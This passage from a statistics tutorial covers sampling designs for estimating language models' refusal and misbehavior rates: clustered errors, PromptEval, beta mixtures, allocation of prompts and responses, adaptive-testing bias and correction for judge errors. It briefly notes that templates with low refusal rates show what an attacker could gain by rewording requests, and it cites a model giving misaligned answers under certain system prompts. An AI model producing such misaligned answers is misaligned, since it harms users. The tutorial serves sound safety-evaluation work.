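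The choice of features matters, because a check of the overall refusal rate would have found nothing wrong here. With only four templates, no such check can test their distribution well, since almost any distribution could have produced those four values.

Clustered standard errors are easier for outside reviewers to check than hierarchical models. Anyone with a table of 50 prompt averages can recompute a clustered standard error in a spreadsheet. To review a hierarchical model, they need the response-level data, the code, the priors and the convergence results, and enough statistical training to spot a missing term. Luettgau and colleagues rate quality control for their own method as highly difficult. They give conventional tests the same rating, because those always produce an answer, with no warning when their assumptions fail.

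### When the methods agree and which to use

When prompts are independent and each has the same number of responses, a linear hierarchical model fitted by restricted maximum likelihood gives exactly the same standard error for the average as the clustered formula, unless the model estimates the variance between prompts as zero. Large effects also tend to be statistically significant under either method. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect language models' judgments, found that a crossed mixed model and errors clustered by item gave the same directions of effect and the same pattern of significant results. Its largest effect was 14 standard errors from zero, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the methods would agree in borderline cases.

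Clustered errors are the better default for estimating one average rate from many independent requests, because they need fewer assumptions and are easier to check. Weidener and colleagues give two reasons for using them for refusals. The first, that clustered errors require no assumption about the distribution of random effects, is a good one. The second, the low intraclass correlation of 0.022, is weaker because that figure does not apply to any single language model.

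A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the tester wants estimates for individual prompts, has very unequal numbers of responses, or needs separate variance components to plan the next test. It also suits expensive tests with little data, if earlier tests can justify the priors.

Neither method is dependable with very few requests. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes ordinary clustered errors as risky with fewer than roughly 20 clusters. With so few, a hierarchical model depends heavily on its priors. If the tester calculates both intervals and they differ noticeably, the usual causes are different weights for the requests, a missing random effect or a badly fitting distribution. Until the tester finds the cause, the wider interval is safer to publish.

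## Estimating results across many templates from a small share of the runs

A tester with 100 templates and 200 requests has a grid of 20,000 cells, each combining one template with one request. Running them all is often too expensive. With 1,000 well-chosen cells, the tester can estimate the average refusal rate almost as precisely as with the full grid, but learns much less about how the rate varies across templates.

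Variation across templates can matter as much as the average. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating the distribution of template scores from a small share of the runs. They treat the median as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get, and the 95th as what an expert might get. For harmful requests, the templates with the lowest refusal rates show what an attacker could achieve by changing only the template.

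### Balanced sampling and the mean rate

PromptEval chooses cells one at a time:

1. Find the templates with the fewest cells so far and pick one at random.
2. Among the requests not yet paired with that template, find those with the fewest cells and pick one at random.
3. Run that cell, and repeat until the budget is spent.

After 1,000 runs, each template has 10 cells and each request has about 5. If the tester instead drew 1,000 cells completely at random, some templates would get only three or four and others 17 or more.

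If the tester wants only the mean rate, the plain average of these cells is enough, and no statistical model is needed. Suppose the refusal rate is 10%, half of the outcome variance lies between requests, and rates vary across templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. For a claim about new requests and new templates, the standard errors are:

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
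| 5 templates on all 200 requests | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 100 templates, balanced cells | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 100 templates on all 200 requests | 20,000 | 1.6 points |

The other 19,000 runs add almost nothing, because most of the remaining error comes from having only 200 requests.

More elaborate methods for estimating the mean don't reliably beat a random sample. *ProEval* (2026) predicts scores on untested prompts from their similarity to tested ones. Using 1% of each benchmark, one version had a smaller error than random sampling on six of nine benchmarks that were new to the method. It did worse on the other three, including DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations.

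### Why ten runs per template exaggerate the spread

The simplest way to estimate the spread is to calculate each template's refusal rate from its 10 cells, but chance inflates the result. At a true rate of 10%, chance alone gives each template's estimate a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/10), or 9.5 percentage points. If all 100 templates had a true rate of exactly 10%, about 35 would show no refusals and about 7 would show a rate of 30% or more, so a tester could easily conclude that the template matters a lot when it has no effect.

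The *method of moments* corrects this by matching the mean and variance of the data to the values a model implies. With n cells per template and an observed rate r for each, the estimate is

variance across templates = variance of r − average of r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

If the true standard deviation is 4 points, the observed rates will have a variance of about 104 squared points. Chance contributes 88 of that, and subtracting it leaves the true variance of 16, the square of 4.

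This removes the exaggeration on average, but the result is still imprecise. With 10 cells for each of 100 templates, the estimate of 16 has a standard error of about 16, so the data would be consistent with any standard deviation from 0 to about 7 points. With 4,000 cells, the range would narrow to about 2 to 5 points.

A tester who assumes a shape for the distribution of rates across templates can also estimate it roughly from the corrected mean and variance. A beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 points puts the middle 90% of templates between about 4% and 17%. The raw rates would put the middle 90% between 0% and 30%.

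Even the full grid slightly exaggerates the spread when each cell has one response. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) points out that scores from a finite set of questions vary more than the underlying rates. If half of the outcome variance comes from chance in the responses, a true standard deviation of 4 points would appear as about 4.3 in the full grid.

### How PromptEval fills in the missing cells

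Some of the chance variation comes from which requests a template happens to get. A template that draws several requests that most templates refuse will look strict even if it isn't. PromptEval adjusts for this with a logistic model:

log[p_iv/(1 − p_iv)] = w_v + a_i

Here p_iv is the probability of refusal for request i in template v, w_v measures how strict the template is, and a_i measures how often the request leads to refusal. Psychometricians call this the Rasch model and use it for exams, with students in place of templates and questions in place of requests. Unlike the logistic hierarchical model, it has no interaction term or partial pooling.

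PromptEval fits the terms by maximum likelihood and then predicts a probability for every cell that the tester did not run. The template's estimated score combines observed and predicted outcomes:

score of template v = (refusals in its 10 cells + sum of p_iv over the other 190 requests)/200

Suppose the model refuses 3 of a template's 10 requests, but it also refuses several of those 10 in most other templates. If the predicted refusal rate for the other 190 requests averages 14%, the template's estimated score is (3 + 26.6)/200, or 14.8%, instead of the 30% given by the 10 requests alone. Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives the distribution and its percentiles.

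The basic version has one term for each template and one for each request, which makes 299 parameters to estimate from 1,000 yes/no outcomes. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried predicting w_v from features of the template's text, so that results from one template help estimate w_v for similar templates. One version used counts of items such as line breaks and colons, another used embeddings, and a third used embeddings from a language model they had fine-tuned on earlier evaluation results. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of templates and requests grow, provided the logistic model is correct.

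### The test on MMLU

To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models with 100 templates on all 57 subjects of MMLU. They then hid most of the results and tried to recover the distribution using 200 to 1,600 cells per subject. The models, which include Llama 3, Falcon and Flan-T5, date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The full grid is still useful for checking an estimation method because it provides the correct answer.

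The comparison method averaged each template's observed cells from the same balanced sample. All versions of PromptEval generally did much better, and those using template features usually did best. Most versions could estimate the median accurately from 200 cells but usually needed more for the 5th and 95th percentiles. PromptEval's advantage shrank when the researchers kept only 20 templates, as expected, because each template then got five times as many cells.

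Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that PromptEval can accurately estimate percentiles across 100 templates with as many runs as two single-template evaluations, which is between 450 and 500 for an average MMLU subject. Tironi and colleagues later published error figures for the same data, and results for the two benchmarks that Mizrahi and colleagues had tested with many paraphrases. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the sorted estimated scores and the sorted true scores.

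| Benchmark | Cells | PromptEval with text features | PromptEval, basic | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 5.90 | 8.53 | 3.68 |
| MMLU | 600 | 2.99 | 5.31 | 2.42 |
| MMLU | 1,500 | 1.05 | 3.11 | 1.49 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 300 | 3.70 | 8.67 | 5.25 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 1,500 | 2.06 | 4.76 | 2.60 |
| LMENTRY | 300 | 5.51 | 8.91 | 6.58 |
| LMENTRY | 1,500 | 5.08 | 4.84 | 3.20 |

With twice as many runs as a single-template evaluation, PromptEval's error on MMLU is roughly 3 to 6 points with text features and 5 to 9 without. That is large compared with the differences between templates. For most of the models, the best and worst templates differed by about 10 points on a typical subject, which for 100 templates suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. Assigning the exact overall mean to every template would give an error of only about 1.6 points.

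Neither study includes that simple guess as a comparison. In practice the guess also requires an estimate of the mean, which might raise its error to between 2 and 2.5 points with 600 cells. By this rough calculation, neither version of PromptEval provided useful information about the spread with that many cells. With 1,500 cells, or 15 per template, the version with text features had an error of 1.05 points, clearly better than the guess.

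Averaging over subjects can hide the effects of templates. Across all of MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues found fairly small differences between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Differences within individual subjects were larger, and templates that worked well in one subject often did not in another. A refusal test that mixes medical, legal and security requests could similarly show little overall effect even if some templates greatly change the refusal rate in one category.

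### Beta mixtures

Tironi and colleagues use only each template's number of positive outcomes and ignore which requests it received. They treat each template's rate as a draw from a mixture of one to four beta distributions and fit the mixture to the counts by maximum likelihood. They choose the number of components with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, then use the percentiles of the fitted mixture as their estimates. This is the beta-binomial model from earlier, applied to templates instead of prompts and extended to allow several components.

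A single beta has only two parameters, which helps when data are scarce. The mixture had a lower average error than basic PromptEval on all three benchmarks at every budget tested. At 300 cells, it was more accurate than basic PromptEval on 93% of the MMLU datasets, each covering one language model and one subject. PromptEval with text features did better than the mixture on BIG-bench Hard at every budget, and on MMLU at budgets of 900 cells or more.

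The curve fitted to template rates should look very different from one fitted to individual requests. Wang models the chance of a correct answer to each question with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy. This distribution's density is highest at 0 and 1, and its intraclass correlation is always 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used the method of moments to fit beta distributions to repeated runs of 16 models on coding problems, and also found most of the probability near 0 and 1. Template rates are averages over many requests, so they usually cluster around the mean. In the refusal example, the beta distribution for templates has a ≈ 5.5 and b ≈ 50.

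Ignoring the requests does limited harm. If a template's 10 cells are a random selection from the 200 requests, the number of refusals is nearly binomial, with a probability equal to the template's refusal rate on the full grid, even if some requests are refused far more often than others. However, the mixture cannot correct for an unlucky draw of requests. It also cannot estimate the spread if each template has only one cell, because the outcomes would look the same whether or not templates differed. On LMENTRY, 300 cells came to little more than one per template.

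### Running whole templates instead

A different approach runs fewer templates, but runs each one on the whole dataset. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, describe theirs as a method of moments because it estimates the mean and variance of a model's score over equivalent versions of the prompts. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest 1 percentage point and 90%.
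2. Define the set of acceptable changes, such as new instructions or a different order of answer choices.
3. Run a reference model on many random versions (they used 100), and find the smallest number of versions whose average usually falls within the margin of the average over all of them.
4. Test every model on that many random versions, and report the distribution of scores.

They tried this on five models that were leading in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MMLU, the standard deviation across versions ranged from under 1 point to about 5.6 points, depending on the model.

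The approach needs no logistic model and works with any scoring rule. Lior and colleagues criticize PromptEval for assuming yes/no outcomes, which makes it harder to apply to generated text. This limitation matters little for refusals, which testers usually score as yes or no.

It is expensive, however. Each version required 198 runs on GPQA-Diamond and 5,700 on MMLU. Lior and colleagues list a cost of $420 for the reference model and $60 to $100 for each of the others. In the refusal example, 1,000 runs would cover only five templates. If the templates came from a very large pool, estimating the mean within 1 point at 90% confidence would take about 43 of them, or 8,600 runs.

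The recipe would give a smaller number than that, because it compares each sample with the average of the same 100 versions the sample was drawn from, so the difference must fall to zero when the sample includes all 100. In the refusal example, about 30 templates would appear to be enough.

The recipe also does little to ensure a good estimate of the spread. Lior and colleagues apply the same margin, 0.01, to the variance of scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest variance they report is 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would fall within the margin for every model. A tester who cares about the spread should set a separate margin for the standard deviation, such as 1 point.

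### What changes for refusals and misbehavior

All of these methods were tested on accuracy. Refusals and misbehavior are often much rarer than correct answers, and they can depend on particular combinations of wording and request.

At a misbehavior rate of 1%, 1,000 cells produce about 10 events, so at least 90 of the 100 templates will probably have none. Basic PromptEval assumes no distribution for the template terms, so it pushes the predicted rate toward zero for a template with no events and may estimate a rate near 10% for a template with one. The estimated distribution would then show many perfectly safe templates and a few dangerous ones, even if every template had the same 1% rate. Text features or partial pooling would reduce this problem, but 10 events provide very little information about 100 templates under any method.

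A 10% refusal rate can cause a similar problem. Suppose about 2 in 11 requests are refused 55% of the time and the rest are never refused. With five cells per request, only about 34 of the 200 requests will show both refusals and answers. In a plain maximum-likelihood fit, a request with the same outcome in every cell provides no information about differences between templates. The comparison of 100 templates then depends on about 170 cells, or fewer than two per template.

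The logistic model also assumes that a template shifts the log-odds of refusal equally for every request. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested this kind of assumption on accuracy tasks with

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst templates' average scores)/(average gap between the best and worst results on a single example)

In the earlier example of two templates that change 190 of 1,000 decisions, this fraction is 95% when the changes cancel and 0% when they all go in the same direction. Sadrieh found an average of 54%, and over 70% on some tasks. The fraction is a ratio of gaps, so it can't be compared directly with shares of variance, and random variation in the responses can raise it. It is still good evidence that no single ranking of templates holds for every example.

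Leaving interactions out of the model has a limited effect on the estimated template scores. When each template has its own term, the fit makes the predicted number of refusals in the template's 10 sampled cells equal the observed number, so the average stays close to the data. Predictions for individual requests are much less reliable. If a model refuses a request in only 3 of the 100 templates, there is an 86% chance that the request's five sampled cells include none of those three. The fitted model will then predict almost no refusals for that request in any template.

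Researchers have applied similar models to safety data to compare language models rather than templates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses responses from up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks, including tests of harmful compliance and excessive refusal. Its statistical models also estimate how strongly each request distinguishes between language models. A tester could add a similar term for how strongly each request distinguishes between templates, but it would be hard to estimate from five cells per request, compared with up to 192 in that study. Even with this term, the model would place all templates on one scale from lenient to strict.

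*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a study of the safety benchmark HarmBench, suggests a way to check whether one scale is enough. If a single trait determines refusals, two language models with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to refuse any given request. By the same logic, if two groups of templates have the same overall refusal rate but differ sharply on medical requests, the tester should estimate the distribution separately for each category of request.

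Sparse sampling works better for finding a template with a very large effect. For example, one of Dubiński and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt included a request for Python formatting. Ten cells with that system prompt would have a 92% chance of including at least one such answer.

The tester should then run any suspicious template again on new cells, because the worst result among 100 templates is partly bad luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluations, especially with small budgets. In the refusal example, at least one of 100 identical templates would probably show a refusal rate of 40% or more in its first 10 cells. Running that template on 100 new cells would usually give a rate between about 4% and 16%.

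## More prompts or more responses per prompt

A tester who can afford 1,000 responses could send 1,000 prompts once each, 50 prompts 20 times each, or something in between. More prompts give a better estimate of one model's behavior rate, as long as they cost nothing extra. Repeating prompts makes sense when new ones are expensive or scarce, or when the tester wants to compare two models.

### Dividing a fixed number of responses

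Suppose the tester draws k prompts independently and collects m responses to each. A prompt's observed refusal rate then has a variance of Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m, and averaging over k prompts divides both terms by k:

Var(π̂) = Var(p)/k + E[p(1 − p)]/(km)

The sample-level term depends on the total number of responses, km, but the prompt-level term depends only on the number of prompts. With a 10% refusal rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, Var(p) and E[p(1 − p)] are both 0.045.

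| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.64 points |
| 50 | 20 | 3.07 points |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives the same formula for a measure of the distance between two language models. It shows that, for a fixed total number of responses, one response per prompt gives the smallest variance whenever the expected result differs at all between prompts and new prompts take no extra resources to obtain.

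This applies to averages. Repeated responses plausibly help more when each prompt's own behavior matters. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), for example, predicts how long a model's response to a given prompt will be. Predictors trained on several responses to fewer prompts did as well as or better than one trained on a single response to every prompt. The predictors also differed in method, so the repeats may not explain the whole result.

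### When a new prompt costs more than a response

New prompts can be expensive if someone has to write and check them, or build a simulated workplace for an AI agent. If a new prompt costs c_p and a response costs c_r, the test costs C = k(c_p + m × c_r). Solving for k and substituting it into the variance gives

Var(π̂) = [Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m] × (c_p + m × c_r)/C

After multiplying out, one term grows with m and another shrinks with it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

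m = √[(c_p/c_r) × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)]

The variance ratio under the root equals (1 − ICC)/ICC, which is 1 in this example. If a new prompt costs 9 times as much as a response, the best m is √9 = 3.

To get an interval of plus or minus h, the tester needs

k = 1.96² × [Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/m]/h²

For an interval of plus or minus 3 points, the options are:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Total cost (in responses) |
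|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 3,850 |
| 2 | 289 | 3,179 |
| 3 | 257 | 3,084 |
| 5 | 231 | 3,234 |
| 20 | 202 | 5,858 |

Sampling three responses per prompt costs 20% less than sampling one. The exact number matters little between two and five, since all of these come within 5% of the minimum cost.

The intraclass correlation matters more than the cost ratio. It was about 0.98 for the two Claude Opus versions tested on protein research, so one response per prompt would be best even at this cost ratio. It was very roughly 0.02 or 0.03 for the misaligned answers to sea-themed questions, which would justify 17 to 21 responses per prompt.

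### Planning for requests, templates and judges

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark construction as drawing a question and then drawing a phrasing for it. They note that in practice each question gets a single hand-written phrasing.

A *design study* (generalizability theory calls it a decision study) predicts the standard error of a test before anyone runs it. Suppose the tester puts N requests into V templates, collects R responses to each prompt and has J judges label every response. The variance of the estimated rate is then

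σ²(request)/N + σ²(template)/V + σ²(request × template)/(NV) + σ²(sampling)/(NVR) + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(request × judge)/(NJ) + σ²(residual)/(NVRJ)

Each variance component is divided by the number of separate draws the test averages over. The formula leaves out effects specific to a template-judge pair, which would add a term divided by VJ.

This example assumes a 10% refusal rate and variance components of 0.030 for requests, 0.0016 for templates, 0.013 for request × template, 0.035 for sampling, 0.0004 for judges, 0.006 for request × judge and 0.004 for the residual. Each design below uses 1,000 responses, and those with three judges need 3,000 judge calls.

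| Design | Standard error, one judge | Standard error, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests, 1 template, 5 responses each | 4.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 requests, 1 template, 1 response each | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 requests, 5 templates, 1 response each | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 requests spread over 100 templates | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

Using five times as many requests barely helps if they all share a single template. The last design gives each request only one template, as in a sparse template grid, and does best with either number of judges. If a tester's claim covers only one template or one judge, the tester should drop the main effect for that factor and add the factor's interaction with requests to the request variance.

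### What a pilot can and cannot settle

A design study needs estimates of the variance components. If no earlier test provides them, the tester can run a small pilot:

1. Draw about 40 requests from the population that the main test will use. If requests come in related groups, draw whole groups, as Miller recommends.
2. Put every request into six to ten templates and collect at least two responses to each prompt.
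3. Have several judges label every response.
4. Estimate the variance components with a mixed model, then calculate the standard error and cost of each affordable design.
5. Repeat the calculation with the components at the ends of their confidence intervals, to see whether the choice of design changes.

The range of six to ten wordings comes from Kishore, whose simulated ratings show that fewer can leave the variance between prompts poorly estimated. With four prompts, the estimate was 0.053, but its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Messing reports that a small pilot led to the same broad design advice as a full run 4.5 times as large. This suggests that a pilot can help choose between, say, more judges and more templates, but it is weaker evidence that a pilot can predict an exact standard error.

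A rough estimate of the intraclass correlation is enough to choose m, the number of responses per prompt. If the true value is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, using three responses per prompt costs at most about 12% more than the best choice. The correlation has a larger effect on the number of prompts needed. With three responses per prompt, the interval of plus or minus 3 points would take 180 prompts at a correlation of 0.2 and 333 at 0.8. A tester with no pilot can avoid the problem by collecting one response per prompt, because the number of prompts required for that interval, 385, then depends only on the overall rate.

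Pilots are least useful for rare behaviors. If 1% of prompts always trigger some misbehavior and the rest never do, a pilot with 40 independent prompts has about a two-thirds chance of including none of them, in which case the estimated variance would be zero.

### Messing's budget experiment

Messing compared three ways of allocating the same number of calls on MMLU, with a pool of 200 questions. Two used a single template: one repeated each call three times, and the other asked each question once. The third, guided strategy used a design study to choose the numbers of questions, templates and repeats.

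Repeating each call three times made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. The guided strategy used its budget on more questions first, so it did better than asking each question once only after the 200 questions ran out. The single-template strategies then stopped improving, while the guided one kept adding templates and roughly halved the error. Its intervals contained the correct accuracy at least 98% of the time, which suggests they were somewhat wider than necessary.

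The halving probably doesn't apply to new questions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in Messing's breakdown of MMLU, and they add to the standard error unless the goal is to estimate accuracy on only those 200 questions. For a claim about similar questions, going from one template to four would lower the standard error by only about 4%.

The finding that repeats add little holds more generally. In an early version of the paper, Messing projected the error of 360 possible designs for the AILuminate safety test. In these designs, a repeat means asking a judge to label the same response again, not asking the tested model for a new one. Using three versions of the judging instructions and three judges, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another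 3% and cost 120 times as much as the original design.

Kishore's simulated ratings show a similar pattern. Five runs of one prompt on one model raised the reliability of a rating from .74 to .78, while four calls split across two prompts and two models raised it to .88. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an experiment on real data that found a much smaller difference. For the same cost, changing the order of the options gave 62.5% agreement and extra repeats gave 60.9%.

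### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Repeats become more useful when the tester wants the difference between two models' rates. Suppose models A and B receive the same k prompts and give m responses to each. The variance of the estimated difference is

Var(π̂_A − π̂_B) = Var(p_A − p_B)/k + {E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]}/(km)

where

Var(p_A − p_B) = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B)

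If both models tend to refuse the same prompts, the covariance cancels much of the prompt-level variance, but not the chance variation, because each model samples its responses independently.

Suppose each model refuses 10% of the time and has an intraclass correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the two models' per-prompt refusal rates have a correlation of 0.95, as might happen with two versions of one model.

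| Prompts × responses per model | Standard error with separate prompts | Standard error with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.32 points | 1.06 points |
| 50 × 20 | 4.35 points | 1.34 points |

For a fixed number of responses, using more prompts is still better, but repeating prompts now reduces precision only slightly. If a new prompt costs 9 times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt rises from 3 to about 9 or 10 for each model.

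Wang measured both parts of the paired variance on tests of correctness for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many settings. Chance in the responses usually contributed more than differences between questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to chance. The ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were evaluated on software-engineering tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 responses per task would let a tester detect differences about a quarter as large as with one response per task.

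For HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant with one response per question and an unpaired analysis. A paired analysis lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many responses per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's result is compatible with Messing's because they concern different quantities. Messing estimated average accuracy, and differences in difficulty between questions contribute fully to the variance of that estimate. In Wang's comparisons, most of that variance cancels, so chance variation in the responses accounts for the larger part of what remains. The benchmarks Wang used also have a fixed number of questions, so extra responses don't replace extra questions.

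The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, chance contributed more of the variance at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between questions contributed more at 0.2. The total variance stayed about the same.

All of Wang's data come from correctness tests, and refusals can behave very differently. Wang's rule of thumb is that with one response per question, a paired difference has about the same variance as one model's outcomes. For the two Claude Opus versions tested on protein research, the rule gives a variance of 0.19, but their matched responses differed so rarely that the actual variance is about 0.009. Using the rule would make the standard error almost five times too large. Extra responses to these prompts would barely improve the estimate.

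To plan a paired test, Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of independent prompts needed to detect a true difference δ. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, with m responses from each model, it is

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × {Var(p_A − p_B) + (E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)])/m}/δ²

In the refusal example, detecting a 3-point difference would take 825 prompts with one response per prompt from each model, or 118 prompts with ten. Miller's example assumes no chance variation in the scores and gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference. That figure is based on a paired variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

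The tester must estimate Var(p_A − p_B) from earlier data and subtract the variance expected from chance. Without that subtraction, the estimate in Wang's MATH500 test with five responses per question was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### When the list of prompts is fixed

When a tester can't add prompts, the remaining choice is how many responses to collect per prompt. Miller's rule is to choose m large enough that E[p(1 − p)]/m is much smaller than Var(p), because further responses then barely change the standard error. With the 50 prompts from the refusal example, the standard error is 4.2 points with one response per prompt, 3.3 with five and 3.07 with 20. It can't fall below 3.0 without more prompts, so most testers could reasonably stop at about five responses.

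If a single token decides the outcome and the developer reveals token probabilities, there is no need to repeat prompts. Miller recommends using the token's probability as the score, which removes the sample-level variance. This works for some multiple-choice questions but not for models that reason before answering, and a single token rarely decides whether a model refuses.

Repeats can also show how far to trust an estimate that is already accurate. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would have the same outcome, one run per task gives the exact score, but a tester who runs each task only once can't know that the outcomes would match. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and used the number of tasks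 whose two runs disagreed to bound the error from the runs they skipped.

With the same number of outputs, 1,100, their intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The guarantee covers only the planned runs of those 880 tasks.

### Putting responses where they are most useful

So far, every prompt has had the same number of responses and every request the same chance of selection. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, instead puts more of the sample where outcomes vary more. If group h makes up a share W_h of the target population, has a standard deviation of S_h and costs c_h per observation, the sample size for that group should be proportional to

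W_h × S_h/√c_h

Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary, with a refusal rate of 2%, and 10% are borderline, with a refusal rate of 82%. Costs are equal, and the tester sends each of 1,000 prompts once.

| Sampling method | Ordinary prompts | Borderline prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 900 | About 100 | 0.95 points |
| Proportional to group size | 900 | 100 | 0.57 points |
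| Neyman allocation | 766 | 234 | 0.52 points |

Most of the gain comes from fixing the group sizes and weighting the results, which any tester who knows each group's share can do. The weights are essential with Neyman allocation. Without them, the estimate would be about 21%, the raw share of refusals among the 1,000 responses, when the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) similarly makes a prompt's chance of evaluation inversely proportional to the square root of its expected cost, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt with four times the expected cost therefore has half the chance.

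The same idea applies to repeated sampling from a fixed list of prompts, where the number of responses to each prompt should be proportional to √[p(1 − p)], with p being the behavior rate for that prompt. The tester doesn't know these rates in advance and has to estimate them while sampling. Kher and colleagues update their estimates after every response, then choose the prompt whose next response should reduce the uncertainty most. They were estimating how many prompts have a rate above a threshold, not the average rate.

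On two benchmarks for AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than cycling through the prompts. On the harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, it needed no fewer responses with a threshold of 95%, because GPT-4o-mini refused most of the prompts at rates above 95% and confirming each one took many responses. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer. These savings apply to a fixed list of prompts, since the method doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having chosen those prompts.

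### How adaptive testing can bias a rate

Deciding when to stop testing based on the results can bias the estimated rate, even if every response is labeled correctly. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, and a tester sends it until the first refusal, then reports one divided by the number of responses. That estimate averages 26%. Continuing until the tenth refusal and reporting 9/(n − 1), where n is the number of responses, removes the bias.

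Checking repeatedly for a significant difference causes a similar problem. If two models have the same rate and the tester checks at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. Testers who want to check early need a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of checks.

Collecting extra responses to prompts because of their early results can bias the estimated rate in either direction. Suppose 1 in 19 prompts is always refused and the others are refused 5% of the time, so the true average is 10%. The tester collects five responses to every prompt, then 20 more for each prompt with at least one refusal. Pooling all the responses gives about 17%, because prompts with early refusals contribute more responses. Averaging the prompts' observed rates gives about 7%, because prompts that happen to have no refusals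 in the first five never get the extra responses that would correct their rates. The first five responses alone give an unbiased estimate, and the tester can use the other 20 to study the prompts that were refused.

Kher and colleagues point out that Bayesian intervals remain valid when earlier results determine the next prompt, while ordinary intervals require a sample size fixed in advance. The Bayesian intervals still depend on the priors.

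If a tester compares two models adaptively and chooses prompts separately for each, part of the estimated difference between the models may come from differences in how their responses are spread across the prompts. Kher and colleagues instead choose each prompt for both models together. In a simulation with half as many responses per model as there were prompts, their method identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts.

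## Correcting rates for mistakes by automated judges

Good sampling gives an accurate estimate of how often the judge reports a refusal, but that rate may differ from how often the model refuses. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it correctly labels 90% of refusals, and a specificity of 0.95, so it wrongly labels 5% of other responses as refusals. If the true refusal rate is 5.9%, this judge will report about 10%. The usual 95% interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9% with 1,000 independent prompts, and from 9.8% to 10.2% with 100,000. Neither interval contains the true rate, and adding prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

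The reported rate is too high because most responses are not refusals, so the judge has many chances to mislabel one as a refusal. These false alarms add 4.7 percentage points in this example, while missed refusals remove 0.6. The same judge would overstate any true rate below one third and understate any above it.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Write q for the observed rate (the share of responses that the judge labels as refusals), and Se and Sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The observed rate combines the refusals that the judge recognizes with the other responses that it mislabels:

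q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the true rate π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. An observed rate of 10% gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. An observed rate of 5% gives zero, because this judge would label 5% of responses as refusals even if the model never refused. A lower observed rate gives a negative number, which testers usually replace with zero.

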